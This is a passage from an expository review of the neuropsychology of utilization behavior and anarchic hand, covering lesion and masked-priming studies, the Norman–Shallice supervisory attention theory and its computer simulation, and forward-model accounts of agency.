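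Recordings of brain activity support this reading. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* (D'Ostilio and Garraux, 2012) describes a 1998 study in which Eimer and Schlaghecken recorded electrical activity over the motor cortex during the task. The recordings first showed preparation of the hand that the prime indicated, then a shift toward the other hand. A rival explanation is that the mask itself primes the opposite response, which can happen if it contains fragments of the opposite arrow. To avoid this, Sumner and colleagues and McBride and colleagues used masks made of random lines.

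Sumner and colleagues gave the task to people with damage in different parts of the frontal lobes. They tested hand movements with buttons, and eye movements by having people look left or right. The supplementary eye field, just in front of the supplementary motor area, plays a similar role for eye movements to the one that area plays for hand movements. The table shows the difference between matching and opposite primes after the longer gap. A negative number is normal and means that matching primes slowed responses.

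| Person | Damage | Hand movements | Eye movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | None | −22 ms | −20 ms |
| CB | Right supplementary motor area and eye field | +54 ms | +14 ms |
| JR | Left supplementary eye field | −34 ms | +16 ms |
| AG | Right medial frontal cortex, farther forward | −40 ms | −16 ms |

CB showed no suppression with either hands or eyes. JR, whose lesion measured only about a third of a cubic centimeter, lacked it only for the eyes. AG had a much larger lesion just in front of these areas and was normal on both tasks. Two more patients, with extensive damage to the lateral premotor cortex, also showed the normal slowing for hand movements. The location of the lesion therefore explains the pattern, not its size. Suppression was unlikely to be just delayed in CB, because a matching prime still sped up his responses at every gap tested, up to 500 ms. Boy, Husain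 and colleagues used brain imaging with a similar task in healthy volunteers (*Supplementary motor area activations in unconscious inhibition of voluntary action*). McBride and colleagues cite their work as linking activity in the supplementary motor area to this suppression.

This is the best evidence that the medial frontal lobe contains a mechanism that actually inhibits actions. It also shows that this inhibition doesn't require a decision, since people can hardly choose to resist responding to an arrow they have not seen.

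In SA, automatic inhibition appeared to fail in one hand. Over 672 trials, her left hand showed the normal pattern, in which matching primes sped up responses at first but slowed them once about 850 ms had passed since the prime. Her right hand was still faster after matching primes at about 1,050 ms. The early speeding was not larger in the right hand, which suggests that the prime had not simply activated that hand too strongly for intact inhibition to suppress. McBride and colleagues concluded that automatic inhibition was disrupted in the anarchic hand. They suggested that this might also explain the hand's strong response to handles, but allowed that the two effects could be independent. Settling that would take a large group of patients, to see whether those with the weakest suppression also respond most to handles.

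The handle experiment may also have measured an effect of location. A handle pointing right puts a conspicuous shape on the right, and some researchers think that affordance effects come from the match between that location and the responding hand. McBride and colleagues tested this with arrows that appeared on the left or right of the screen. Location affected the speed of both hands about equally, but her anarchic right hand made 62 of the 66 errors, most often when the target arrow pointed left but appeared on the right. That hand may have been responding to the handle's location as well as to the handle itself.

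### From SA and CB to utilization behavior

SA's hand grasped objects against her will, but she did not peel apples, put on spectacles or read out the contents of a wallet. The direction of a handle guides where the hand grips, whereas utilization behavior depends on what an object is for. Her results therefore bear most directly on the reach and grip that begin the behavior, and much less on the use that follows.

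Her disease also differs from C.U.'s stroke. Fisher's 2000 review, *Alien hand phenomena*, divides the published cases into two unrelated groups, one with lesions of the corpus callosum or the medial frontal cortex and the other with corticobasal degeneration. SA belongs to the second group. Her brain scan showed slightly more shrinkage in the parietal than in the frontal regions, more on the left than on the right, with loss of volume in both caudate nuclei. Her case is therefore weak evidence for parietal release, and her missing suppression cannot be attributed to the supplementary motor area.

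Sumner and colleagues chose CB because his lesion was in the right place, not because of any utilization behavior. His results raise a problem for the idea of a double anarchic hand, because suppression was absent for both hands even though the damage was on only one side. Sumner and colleagues consider this natural, since each supplementary motor area represents movements of both hands. If they are right, it is unclear why damage to one area should leave only the opposite hand anarchic, or what a second lesion adds.

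CB's average speed and overall error rate were normal, although in a second run with a 150 ms gap he made errors on 8.8 percent of trials with opposite primes and only 1.3 percent with matching ones. Losing automatic suppression evidently biased his responses, but he could still do what the experimenter had asked. Lhermitte's patients, by contrast, often went on using the objects after he told them to stop. Either they had lost automatic suppression much more completely, or they had lost some form of deliberate control as well.

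Researchers could test the double anarchic hand hypothesis directly by giving both of McBride and colleagues' tasks to a patient like C.U. The hypothesis predicts that both hands would show an exaggerated handle effect and no suppression. Normal suppression in such a patient would be strong evidence against the most specific version of the release theory.

### Lesions outside the medial frontal lobe

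Many patients with utilization behavior have damage elsewhere. Iaccarino and colleagues, citing a group study by De Renzi's team, describe the lesions as varied in site and kind. *“Frontal lobe” utilization behavior associated with paramedian thalamic infarction*, published by Eslinger and colleagues in 1991, describes a patient whose stroke was in the thalamus, near the midline. Hashimoto and colleagues described utilization behavior after a stroke in the right thalamus in 1995. Degos and colleagues described a patient whose damage involved the head of the right caudate nucleus and the left anterior cingulate cortex. In 2002 Ishihara and colleagues reported on a 72-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the white matter, the nerve fibers beneath the cortex, in the upper left frontal lobe. He used objects that the examiners presented to him and objects that lay nearby.

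Defenders of the release theory can reply that these places belong to one circuit. Fibers run from the frontal cortex through the white matter to the caudate nucleus and its neighbors, then through other deep structures to the thalamus, and back to the frontal cortex. A stroke anywhere on this loop could stop the frontal lobe from working even if the cortex is healthy. Eslinger and colleagues interpreted their thalamic case this way, and Ishihara and colleagues called utilization behavior a white matter disconnection syndrome.

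Studies of masked priming give the reply some independent support. D'Ostilio and Garraux describe a study by Aron and colleagues of 15 people with Huntington's disease, which destroys cells in the caudate nucleus and nearby structures and causes involuntary movements called chorea. Patients with severe chorea lacked the normal suppression, while those with mild chorea showed more of it than healthy people did. In the same study, brain imaging of healthy volunteers found changes in the caudate nucleus and the thalamus during suppression. So two of the places where a stroke can produce utilization behavior also take part in automatic inhibition. Sumner and colleagues think these structures receive the inhibition rather than generate it, which would still make them part of the circuit. D'Ostilio and Garraux suggest that failed automatic suppression could explain utilization behavior, but this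 is only a hypothesis because the patients they discuss had other disorders.

The circuit also makes the theory harder to refute, because it passes through so much of the brain that most large frontal or deep strokes will affect it. To be informative, the theory has to predict how often damage to the circuit should produce the behavior. Lagarde and colleagues studied 39 patients and found grasping or imitation in 34, but utilization behavior in only two. According to Iaccarino and colleagues, both of these had behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia. None of the 21 patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, which also damages this circuit, showed utilization behavior. Damage to the circuit is evidently not enough to produce it, although a slow disease may disturb the circuit less abruptly than a stroke does.

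Lagarde and colleagues also compared the severity of each sign with the density of gray matter across the brain. Grasping was associated with changes in the upper right frontal lobe and the lower temporal lobes on both sides. Imitation was associated with changes in the right insula, which lies folded beneath the side of the brain, the left medial frontal gyrus, and the left precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. Grasping, unlike imitation, was related to almost all the executive tests, which measure planning, inhibition and switching. Losing a single inhibitory mechanism would not obviously produce two signs with such different profiles. Lagarde and colleagues concluded that environmental dependency involves a network of frontal and parietal areas. This again gives the parietal lobe a role, but Lhermitte's explanation requires that lobe to be active and unrestrained, and a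 link between imitation and changes in parietal tissue is not evidence for that. Only two patients used objects, too few to map utilization behavior itself.

In *Anarchy in the brain*, Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues (2024) examined the connections between brain areas in three patients who had anarchic left hands after different kinds of damage. The patients had no area of damaged gray matter in common, but they shared disconnections in the corpus callosum, in long fiber tracts within the hemisphere and in the tract that descends to the spinal cord. This supports the view that cutting a connection can matter as much as destroying an area. It gives less support to the claim that anarchic hand comes from the supplementary motor area in particular. C.U.'s corpus callosum, however, was intact. Three cases also cannot show that the shared disconnections caused the symptom. Long tracts cross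 so much of the brain that quite different lesions can cut the same one. None of the three patients showed utilization behavior at any assessment, although all of them grasped objects involuntarily.

Grasping without use is the hardest of these findings to reconcile with the release theory. Release might be expected to make a hand take hold of things, as it did in SA and Pacella and colleagues' patients, but utilization behavior goes much further. Della Sala retells Lhermitte's story of a 52-year-old woman who noticed medical instruments in his surgery and picked up a syringe. Lhermitte undid his trousers, and she bent down to give him the injection. Loss of inhibition may explain why she did not hold back, but it does not explain why she picked up the syringe rather than anything else in the room, or how she put the steps of giving an injection in the right order.

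## Second explanation: failed supervision of learned routines

Giving an injection takes several steps, but someone who has given hundreds no longer has to plan each one. Before Lhermitte's 1983 paper, the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice had argued in *Attention to Action* (1980) that practiced sequences like this can run from start to finish without deliberate attention. People need attention when they do something new, change a plan partway through or stop themselves from following a habit. Frontal damage could therefore leave a person's routines intact while weakening the system that keeps them in line with what the person means to do.

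Norman and Shallice call a learned action routine a schema. Large schemas contain smaller ones, so the schema for driving a car activates schemas for steering, stopping and overtaking, and these activate others for braking or changing gear. A schema is dormant when it plays no part in what the person is doing. An activated schema is ready for use, and its activation value rises and falls with the situation. When this value passes a threshold, the schema begins to control behavior.

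A schema gets part of its activation from the surroundings. Each schema has trigger conditions, the circumstances it suits, and the better the scene matches them, the more activation it receives. Schemas also inhibit one another, especially when they need the same hand or mental resources. This widens existing differences in activation, so two incompatible schemas rarely pass the threshold together. Norman and Shallice named this automatic competition contention scheduling. The selected schema keeps control until it finishes, unless something switches it off or a more active schema takes a resource it needs. Norman and Shallice also suggested that practice may lower a schema's threshold, which would make familiar actions easier to trigger.

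The supervisory attentional system monitors this process and adds activation to some schemas or removes it from others. It cannot select a schema directly, and when it stops intervening, each schema's activation returns to its usual level. A strong enough trigger can therefore override deliberate attention even in a healthy person. Norman and Shallice give the example of the Stroop test, in which the habit of reading interferes when people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color.

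Everyday slips show what happens when supervision lapses for a moment. One of the two psychologists had decided not to take another bite of a very rich cake, but ate it when his attention wandered briefly. The psychologist James Reason described a man who went to his garage to drive to work but stopped to put on his gardening boots and jacket. Reason also asked 35 healthy people to keep diaries of such slips. *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (Cooper and Shallice, 2000) reports that they averaged just under one slip a day. Reason's participants typically rated their distraction at the time as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

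On this theory, a distracted person's supervisory system is temporarily occupied, whereas a patient's is permanently damaged. The comparison is incomplete because the man in the gardening boots presumably realized his mistake, but patients with utilization behavior see nothing strange in what they have done. Norman and Shallice could explain this difference, since they assume that reflecting on one's own actions also depends on the supervisory system. Damage to it could therefore remove both patients' control over their actions and their surprise at them.

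### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A pack of cards lies on the desk while an examiner asks the patient a question. The sight of the cards gives the schema "deal the cards" an input of 60, and the question gives the schema "answer the question" an input of 30. Each schema's activation is its input minus half of the other schema's activation, with a minimum of zero. A schema takes control when its activation passes 50.

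| Situation | Input to "answer" | Input to "deal" | Activation of "answer" | Activation of "deal" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, no supervisory input | 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 | Deals the cards |
| Question, supervisory system adds 45 to "answer" | 75 | 60 | 60 | 30 | Answers |
| Gap between questions, no supervisory input | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | Deals the cards |
| Gap between questions, supervisory system removes 20 from "deal" | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | Does neither |

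Without supervision, "deal the cards" stands at 60, and half of that cancels the entire input to "answer the question." With supervision, "answer the question" starts at 75, loses 15 to its rival and ends at 60. It then subtracts 30 from "deal the cards," which falls below the threshold. The cards prompt dealing as strongly as before. The supervisory system has strengthened only "answer the question," which suppresses "deal the cards" through competition.

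This doesn't work in the gap between questions, when there is no other action to strengthen. To sit quietly in front of the cards, a healthy person has to remove activation from "deal the cards."

The theory less easily explains why the woman in Lhermitte's surgery picked up the syringe. One can always say afterwards that the schema for giving an injection must have had the highest activation, since that is what she did. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers need to measure the strength of a trigger separately from the patient's response. Archibald and colleagues came close to doing this in their 2005 study of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Iaccarino and colleagues report that the children's use of objects was related to how visible and how familiar the objects were. The theory predicts both relationships, although the children did not have frontal lesions.

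### Patient L.E.

Shallice and colleagues applied the theory to a patient, L.E., who had damage to the lower part of the inner surface of both frontal lobes. L.E. used irrelevant objects both in Lhermitte's procedure and during the incidental test.

This happened most often in the short gaps between tasks. It also happened more often during listening and speaking tasks than during tasks that involved the eyes and hands.

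The theory can account for the gaps because a schema that has taken control of behavior normally keeps it until it has finished. While L.E. was answering a question, an object could trigger an action only by overcoming the schema for answering. Once the answer was complete, that schema was no longer active, and no other schema competed with those triggered by the objects on the desk. An intact supervisory system would have kept L.E. from using the objects until the next question.

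The difference between the two kinds of task could arise in two ways. First, the paper and pencil in a drawing task may trigger the schema for drawing, much as the cards trigger dealing. If they give the drawing schema an input of 75 in the worked example, drawing ends at 60 and dealing at 30 without help from the supervisory system. A spoken question provides no such trigger. Second, drawing may inhibit dealing more strongly than speaking does, because drawing and dealing both need the hands. Suppose that answering and dealing each reduce the other by only a tenth of their own activation, instead of half. Even when the supervisory system adds 45 to answering, the two schemas end at about 70 and 53. Both pass the threshold, so the patient deals the cards while answering.

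However, the difference between tasks is weak evidence for the theory. Drawing occupies a hand and keeps the eyes on the paper, so almost any explanation of utilization behavior predicts that patients will use fewer objects while drawing. The difference between listening to a question and waiting for the next one is more informative. L.E.'s hands were equally free at both times, so a simple loss of inhibition over the hands would not explain why the behavior was worse between questions, but a theory in which actions compete does. Even so, L.E. may just have looked at the examiner during questions and at the desk between them.

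L.E.'s use of objects between tasks also does not rule out an attempt to please the examiner, because a patient who has finished one task and sees a pack of cards may assume that the cards are the next task.

The theory gives a good reason to separate incidental from induced utilization, as Shallice and colleagues did. A patient who uses a glass only when the examiner presents it may have an intact supervisory system, and may be deliberately adding activation to drinking because they believe the examiner wants the glass used. Incidental utilization is much harder to produce when supervision works, because the system should be favoring the assigned task. L.E. showed the incidental form, so the case supports the theory only for patients like L.E. Some of Lhermitte's patients may have had a different problem.

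L.E.'s lesion also matters for the first explanation. The supplementary motor area, which C.U. lost on both sides, lies higher on the inner surface of the frontal lobe than L.E.'s damage. If that area was healthy in L.E., losing it can't be necessary for utilization behavior.

In 1994, Brazzelli and colleagues described another patient with incidental utilization, a 16-year-old girl called P.G. A herpes infection of the brain had damaged the orbital and inner surfaces of both her frontal lobes and her cingulate cortex. Iaccarino and colleagues note that her doctors considered the behavior consistent with supervisory failure. She also had other striking symptoms, such as sometimes speaking in a falsetto voice, so her case matches this explanation less specifically than L.E.'s does.

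### The computer model

For almost twenty years the theory was described only in words, so nobody could be sure that a system of competing schemas would manage an ordinary task or make the errors that patients make. Cooper and Shallice therefore wrote a computer program that simulates someone making instant coffee from a hospital breakfast tray. The tray holds 13 objects, including a packet of coffee, a sugar bowl, a milk carton and items not needed for coffee, such as salt and orange juice. The program has 22 schemas, ranging from "prepare instant coffee" down to "pick up."

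They chose coffee because Schwartz and colleagues had filmed a patient, H.H., at 28 breakfasts. H.H. had damage to the inner surface of both frontal lobes, mostly on the right, and showed action disorganization syndrome. During the study he put oatmeal in his coffee mug nine times and butter twice.

On every cycle, the program updates each schema's activation *A* by the rule

$$A_{t+1} = \sigma\left(P\,\sigma^{-1}(A_t) + I_t\right)$$

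where *I* is the schema's input on that cycle. The function σ turns accumulated input, which can be any number, into an activation between 0 and 1. The program works backward from the current activation to the accumulated input behind it, keeps a proportion *P* of that, adds the new input and converts the total into the next activation. Cooper and Shallice set *P* at 0.80, so activation builds up and fades gradually. With no input, it drifts to a resting value of 0.10. A schema takes control when its activation passes 0.60.

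The input combines four influences, plus a little random noise:

$$I = c\,[\,s\,S + (1-s)\,L\,] + (1-c)\,[\,w\,T + (1-w)\,E\,]$$

*S* is the schema's excitation of itself, and *L* is the effect of its competitors, which is usually inhibitory. *T* is the input from above, either from the supervisory system or the larger schema that the action belongs to. *E* is the input from objects in the surroundings. The weights *c*, *s* and *w* lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much each influence counts.

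When a schema in control completes a step, the program marks that step as done and inhibits the action that achieved it, so that the next can take over. In a typical normal run, the program carried out twelve actions. It opened a packet of coffee and emptied it into the mug, added sugar with a spoon, then opened the milk and poured some in.

To imitate brain damage, Cooper and Shallice lowered *w*. This weakens the input from above and automatically strengthens the input from objects. They ran 50 trials at each of 101 settings, with these results:

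| Value of *w* | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.95 | Made the coffee without errors |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | Left out steps, repeated others and sometimes kept using the wrong object |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | Usually completed one or more parts of the task, with idle handling of objects in between |
| Below 0.35 | Showed no organized behavior, and mostly picked up and put down a single object |

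The decline was uneven. With *w* between 0.50 and about 0.57, the actions lost the organization they still had at somewhat lower settings, and near 0.57 none of them contributed to making coffee. If *w* corresponds to anything in the brain, a slightly milder injury could therefore produce worse behavior, which seems odd.

Cooper and Shallice compared the program's behavior at settings between 0.60 and 0.75 with that of H.H. and similar patients, and found a fair resemblance. The program omitted and repeated steps as the patients did, but it hardly ever used the wrong object, whereas H.H. put oatmeal in his coffee. Cooper and Shallice discussed utilization behavior only in passing, noting that the way the program handled objects at settings below 0.35 resembled some of what Shallice and colleagues had seen in 1989.

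This success is quite limited, because repeatedly lifting and putting down a spoon is toying, the lowest of the three grades in the 1989 study. The program did not perform a complete, well-ordered action that the task didn't call for, such as pouring a drink and swallowing it, which is the part of utilization behavior that most needs explaining. Cooper and Shallice also did not simulate gaps between tasks or a task that required only speech, which would have allowed them to compare the program with L.E.

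The shortfall probably comes from how the simulation imitated damage. The single weight *w* sets both how strongly the supervisory system influences a schema and how strongly a larger schema influences its parts, so lowering it weakens supervision and also breaks up the routines. Patients with utilization behavior seem to have lost only supervision, since they still perform the steps of pouring, peeling and candle-lighting in the right order. A better simulation would cut the supervisory input and leave the links within each routine intact. It could then test whether a jug and a glass alone can start the whole sequence of pouring and drinking.

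One simulation result hints that they could. When Cooper and Shallice instead increased how strongly the schemas excited themselves, the program picked up the sugar bowl, drank from it and put it down before it had made any coffee. The three steps were in a sensible order and unrelated to the task, although a sugar bowl is not normally used for drinking.

A further difficulty is F.K., who has been diagnosed with both action disorganization and utilization behavior. He tended to repeat steps he had already completed, such as adding milk to tea. The program never did this, because it kept a reliable record of what it had done. Cooper and Shallice suggested that errors or decay in this record might produce the repetition, but they did not test the idea.

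The program did better with an unrelated disorder. People with Parkinson's disease are often slow to start a series of actions but fairly normal once they have begun. When Cooper and Shallice reduced the schemas' self-excitation in a slightly simplified version of the program, the first action came after about 1,439 cycles instead of 113, while the rest of the task took 445 cycles instead of 390. This result gives only modest support to competition between schemas as a general mechanism, because the program has eight adjustable parameters and a model that flexible can match quite a few disorders.

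*The simulation of action disorganisation in complex activities of daily living* (Cooper, Schwartz and colleagues, 2005) used a later version of the program to examine three possible causes of disorganized action. One of them, already used in the first program, combined weaker input from above with stronger triggering by objects.

Schwartz and colleagues had also objected to the theory itself. According to Norman and Shallice, contention scheduling controls routine actions and the supervisory system controls new or difficult ones, so it is puzzling that a failure of supervision should affect a routine action like pouring water. Schwartz and colleagues proposed that the fault lay within the control of routines. This seems right for H.H., whose routines broke down, but it is less convincing for utilization behavior. Refraining from pouring water when a full carafe is within reach requires supervision,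 even if pouring it may not, and Norman and Shallice had included resisting temptation among the tasks that require the supervisory system.

### Whether routines need schemas

In the computer program, every routine is a separate unit with its own activation, and large units control smaller ones. Botvinick and Plaut argued in 2004 that this structure is unnecessary. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, a thesis that compares the two approaches, explains that they used a connectionist network, made of many simple connected units, to learn which steps tend to occur together. Their network was recurrent, meaning that its internal state after each step influences the choice of the next.

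Such a network stores the routine only as a pattern spread across its connections, with no part that corresponds to "add sugar." When someone adds sugar after coffee and before milk, the network's state at each moment reflects what has just happened, and that is enough to produce the next step. An observer can still describe the behavior as tasks made up of subtasks, but the brain need not contain that hierarchy.

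Cooper and Shallice had anticipated this approach in 2000, when they discussed earlier recurrent networks. They knew of none that could account for omitted steps and errors of order. They thought this was because such networks store the grouping of steps and their order together, so damage could hardly disturb one without the other. Botvinick and Plaut addressed this challenge by modeling impaired as well as normal behavior.

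The thesis offers a different reply, based on two experiments in which people readily adapted routine behavior to changing circumstances and in which factors other than how often steps had occurred together influenced what they did next. Someone who has always added sugar before milk, for example, can easily add the milk first when the sugar is late, whereas a network trained only on the usual order might well have trouble. This counts against learned association as a complete account of routine action, but it doesn't establish that the brain contains separate schemas, because some other addition to the network might make it equally flexible.

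This dispute matters less for utilization behavior than one might expect, because both sides agree that circumstances can trigger well-practiced actions. A network trained extensively on using carafes and glasses could produce pouring and drinking without containing a schema for either. The network account might even explain more easily why patients carry out the whole sequence, since each step helps trigger the next without a larger schema.

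The dispute matters more for supervision, because Norman and Shallice's supervisory system works by raising or lowering the activation of schemas and cannot work without them. If Botvinick and Plaut are right, current intentions must influence behavior in some other way, for instance as another input to the network. The theory would still attribute utilization behavior to weak control over practiced actions, but it would need a new explanation of how that control works.

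### What the theory predicts about executive tests

Norman and Shallice proposed that the supervisory system plans, corrects errors, handles unfamiliar situations and overcomes strong habits, so its role extends beyond controlling responses to objects such as glasses and playing cards. They found that the likely effects of damage to it matched published findings on frontal patients well. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, people sort cards by one feature, such as color, and then have to switch to another. Frontal patients often keep sorting by the old feature, even after the examiner tells them they are wrong. Norman and Shallice also cited a 1974 study by Perret in which patients with frontal lesions did worse than any other group on the Stroop test.

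They also explained why the same patients can be both too persistent and too easily distracted. If one schema is much more active than the rest, a patient who lacks this supervision can't stop following it. If several are about equally active, small changes in the surroundings can change which one is most active, and the patient moves from one action to another.

The theory predicts that patients with incidental utilization should do badly on executive tests. They should do worse than patients with frontal lesions of similar size who leave objects alone, and those who use objects most should tend to have the lowest scores. These predictions don't apply to patients who show only induced utilization, because their supervisory system may be intact. C.U. is a problem for the theory because he eventually passed such tests while his utilization behavior continued.

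The tests are not equally useful for checking this. In *Extending the contention scheduling model of routine action selection*, Cooper (2009) had to add a component for working memory and inference to adapt the program to the card-sorting test, in which people must discover the sorting rule themselves. A patient could therefore fail at card sorting because they had trouble working out the rule, even if the supervisory system could still favor one action over another. The Stroop test is closer to the carafe situation because the examiner states the rule and the patient only has to follow it despite a stronger habit.

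Researchers also gave F.K. a task designed for this question. He saw an irrelevant cue, then had to find a target among other items. *Constraints on task-based control of behaviour following frontal lobe damage* reports that he could repeat the instructions but often responded to the item that matched the cue instead of the target. He did this less when more time passed between the cue and the search. This is what one would expect if the cue briefly strengthened one response and the instructions were too weak to outweigh it until the effect faded.

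Balani, Soto and Humphreys suggested in 2012 that F.K. failed to give task goals priority over other information he was holding in mind, and had trouble inhibiting a response once the wrong information had become active. These two problems correspond fairly well to the supervisory system's two ways of intervening, adding activation and removing it. If they can occur separately, the prediction about executive tests becomes less definite, because a patient might keep enough of one ability to pass a particular test. F.K.'s carbon monoxide poisoning also damaged his temporal lobes, so his results may not hold for patients with purely frontal damage.

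### Copied gestures

The theory explains imitation less well. Besnard and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that it does not account for imitation at all, and Iaccarino and colleagues agree that copying is hard to interpret as an overlearned action set off by a trigger. Lhermitte's patients copied military salutes, which could be a learned routine for someone who has served in the army, but they also copied meaningless gestures, which few people can have practiced in response to seeing a doctor make them.

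This is a serious gap because imitation was more common than utilization behavior in Lhermitte's group study. A theory limited to practiced routines would not explain the patients who only imitated, and imitation in the rest would need a separate explanation.

Its defenders could answer that copying is itself a practiced routine. People learn a great deal by copying others, so they may have a general schema for copying any gesture. The computer program already has a similarly general schema for picking things up, which applies to a spoon or a packet of sugar. But proposing a schema this general comes close to assuming what needs to be explained. It also suggests that small children, whose self-control is still developing, should copy the examiner freely, which Lhermitte's youngest controls did not do.

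Researchers could test this answer by comparing how readily patients copy gestures they have often made and gestures that nobody makes. If copying depends on separate learned routines, patients should copy the familiar gestures much more readily. If they copy both kinds equally readily, either they have a general schema for copying or their imitation has a cause largely unrelated to routines.

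## Third explanation: no represented goal to check an action against

*Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action* (Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert, 2000) proposes a third explanation, that the patient has no current goal for an action to contradict. Most people who caught themselves copying a doctor's salute would stop, because they would notice that saluting had nothing to do with what they meant to do. On this account, a patient without a goal has nothing to compare the action with, so when an object prompts an action, the patient neither holds back nor finds anything wrong afterwards. *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) sets out the same framework and applies it to several other disorders, including anarchic hand and phantom limbs.

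The framework comes from research on how the brain controls movement, and it distinguishes three states of the body and the objects around it. The desired state is the one that would meet the current goal, such as having a comb in the hand. The actual state is the present one, which the brain can only estimate from the senses, the commands it has sent to the muscles and its predictions. The predicted state is the one that should follow from the latest command.

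Two mechanisms connect these states. A controller, or inverse model, finds the command that will bring about a desired state. A predictor, or forward model, receives a copy of that command and forecasts its result.

The brain uses the forecast twice. Before the movement, it compares the predicted state with the desired state and adjusts the command if they differ. Once the movement begins, it compares the forecast with sensory feedback, which helps it tell its own movements from changes with other causes. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* warns against confusing the two comparisons, since only the first can correct an action before it has any effect.

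### Reaching for a comb

Suppose a woman wants to comb her hair and a comb is on the table. Her desired state is her hand on the comb, and her estimated actual state is her hand in her lap. The controller finds a command to move her hand from her lap to the comb, using the comb's shape and position to adjust the reach and grip. The predictor forecasts that her hand will land on the comb. This matches the desired state, so the reach goes ahead, and a moment later she sees and feels what the predictor forecast.

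Now suppose the same woman is talking to a doctor and wants to keep her hands in her lap. The comb still prompts a reach, and the predictor again forecasts a hand on the comb. The forecast conflicts with the desired state, so she suppresses the movement. Without a desired state, the forecast would be the same, but her brain would have nothing to compare it with.

| Person | Desired state | Predicted state | Comparison before the movement | Outcome |
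|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, wants the comb | Hand on comb | Hand on comb | Match | Takes the comb |
| Healthy, wants to sit still | Hand in lap | Hand on comb | Mismatch | Suppresses the reach |
| Anarchic hand, wants to sit still | Hand in lap | Hand on comb | Mismatch | The hand takes the comb and the patient objects |
| Utilization behavior | None | Hand on comb | Not possible | Takes the comb and sees nothing wrong |

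The later comparison does not help the patient with utilization behavior either. The predictor works normally, so the hand arrives where it should and feels as it should.

Blakemore and colleagues describe experiments in which healthy people also notice little about their own movements. Fourneret and Jeannerod asked volunteers to draw a straight line on a screen without seeing their hand. The screen gave false feedback, so they had to move their hand off course to keep the line straight. They succeeded but thought their hand had moved straight ahead. According to *The psychology of volition*, people miss such deviations up to about 15 degrees. When a target jumped in an experiment by Castiello and colleagues, volunteers began to correct their reach more than 200 ms before they became aware of the jump.

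These results make it more plausible that a patient could comb their hair without noticing anything odd. But the volunteers had a goal and reached it, so the experiments show only that success can keep people from noticing an error. They don't show that people overlook an action when they have no goal.

It is also unclear whether the account involves one deficit or two. Blakemore and colleagues list two, saying that the patient is unaware of any goal and fails to inhibit responses to objects. Iaccarino and colleagues, in their summary, derive the second from the first, since without a desired state the brain has no basis for inhibiting anything. This fits what Blakemore and colleagues propose for healthy people, in whom the current intention inhibits the actions that objects prompt. The masked priming results, however, suggest that another kind of inhibition works without intention. A patient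 with no goal should still have that kind, so the account holds only if it is too weak to stop a hand from taking a comb or the patient has lost it as well.

### What each patient's report implies

The main evidence for the account is the contrast with anarchic hand. Blakemore and colleagues quote a 1981 report by Goldberg and colleagues on a woman whose right hand had picked up a pencil and begun scribbling. She indicated that she had not started the movement herself, and complained that the arm "will not do what I want it to do." She could only make this complaint if she knew what she wanted and could tell that the arm was doing something else. She must therefore still have represented her desired state and compared the movement with it, but her intention failed to influence the hand.

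A patient with utilization behavior makes no such complaint. Iaccarino and colleagues report that the patient claims to have wanted to perform the action. If the patient had a desired state of sitting still and could compare it with the action, they should show some sign of conflict. On this account, they show none because the desired state is missing, so the fault occurs at an earlier stage than in anarchic hand.

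Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control, in which they feel that an outside force is moving them. One such patient said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." Unlike the woman with the pencil, these patients usually make the movements they intended. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that they are unaware of the predicted state, so the movement seems to come from nowhere. The framework can explain three different reports by removing a different part of the same system each time. Covering all three with one system is an advantage, but the 2002 article presents no new measurements from patients with utilization behavior, and a diagram with this many parts could fit many other reports.

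Blakemore and colleagues are also inconsistent about what is missing. They write in one place that the patient has no awareness of goals and intended actions, and in another that the patient does not form any intentions. Only the stronger claim, that no goal has formed, explains why the action goes ahead. A goal that the patient could not report might still be used in the comparison and stop the hand, just as the volunteers corrected their reach before they knew the target had moved.

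According to Pacherie, Frith and colleagues attributed anarchic hand to damage to the supplementary motor area on one side, and utilization behavior to damage to a higher system that holds goals. C.U. is difficult to fit into this scheme, because he had lost both supplementary motor areas but accepted what his hands did. The higher system is similar to Norman and Shallice's supervisory system, so the second and third explanations overlap, but the third adds an explicit reason why patients accept their actions.

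### Two theories of how people recognize their own actions

Pacherie asks what the contrast between the two disorders shows about the sense of agency, the experience of being the one who is acting. According to the comparator theory, this experience comes from the predictions and comparisons that control movement. Part of the evidence for this is intentional binding, in which people judge a voluntary action and its result to be closer together in time than they were. In one experiment, volunteers were about to press a button when a magnetic pulse to the brain made their finger press it involuntarily. The binding disappeared, even though they had intended to make the same movement.

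Pacherie argues that the comparator theory cannot explain the contrast by itself. In both disorders the hand reaches accurately, grips properly and corrects its errors, so the motor system evidently has the desired, actual and predicted states it needs. If the sense of agency came only from comparing these states, both groups of patients should feel the same about what their hands do.

According to the other theory, the narrative theory, people work out what they are doing by fitting their behavior into a story about themselves. Children who reach a goal by luck often say they meant to do it. People whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated invent reasons for actions that the right hemisphere started. But it is hard to see why the same storytelling process would lead one patient to disown an action and another to accept a similar one. Pacherie considers whether some people were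 already more inclined to disown their actions before they fell ill, but rejects this because such people should be equally common in both groups.

A better version of the narrative theory holds that patients with utilization behavior have a damaged narrator, which accepts every action without checking it. Pacherie finds some support for this in the reasons they give. People acting on a hypnotic suggestion invent personal motives, whereas these patients say that it seemed the thing to do or that the examiner wanted it, and hardly mention their own desires. This conflicts a little with Iaccarino and colleagues' report that patients say they wanted to do it. The difference matters because an impersonal reason fits a patient with no goal of their own, while a patient who says "I wanted to" is claiming to have had one. The impersonal reason may also just be a truthful account of what the patient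 thought the examiner was asking for.

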